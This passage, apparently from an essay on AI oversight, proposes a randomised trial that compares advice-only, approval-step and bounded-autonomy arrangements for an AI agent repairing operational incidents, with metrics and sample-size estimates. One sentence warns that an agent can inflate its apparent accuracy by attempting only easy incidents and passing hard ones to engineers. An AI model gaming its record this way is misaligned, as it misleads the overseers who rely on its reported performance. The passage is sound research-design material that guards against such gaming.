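- With advice, an engineer sees the diagnosis and proposed repair, and makes any change.
- With an approval step, the engineer sees the same material and can let the agent run the repair.
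- With bounded autonomy, the agent runs the repair within its limits and reports afterwards.

Every group gets proposals from the same agent, so a difference in recovery can't come from one group having a better model. If a fixed script already covers the incident, the company should add the script as a fourth group. The company should leave out repairs that can't be undone and incidents where any of the arrangements would be reckless.

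Narya's methods would help here too. Researchers should keep incidents from the same fault in the same group, since the first repair affects the next incident. They should also measure time from random assignment and count damage to neighbouring services, as Narya counted interruptions on the servers that received customers' machines.

As in the payment company's comparison, the main results to compare are waiting times, wrong changes and whether faults return. If the agent passes a difficult incident to an engineer, that incident should still count in the group it was assigned to. Otherwise, as Zhao and colleagues warn, an agent can appear more accurate by attempting only easy cases and leaving the rest to people. Researchers should also report the worst incidents separately, since an average can hide a few very long outages.

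A trial would probably detect a difference in speed quickly, but measuring harm takes longer. The trial would need about 770 incidents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a wrong-action rate of 3 per cent from one of 1 per cent. For the same chance of distinguishing serious harm in two incidents per 1,000 from one per 1,000, it would need about 23,500 in each group. Both figures assume that incidents are independent, so a real trial would need more.

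A network with 3,000 suitable incidents a day could fill three groups of 23,500 in under a month. A company with 30 a month would need more than six years to fill even three groups of 770, and would have replaced the agent several times by then. Smaller companies would have to pool their incidents or rely on large operators to publish their results, including the number of incidents in which nothing went wrong.
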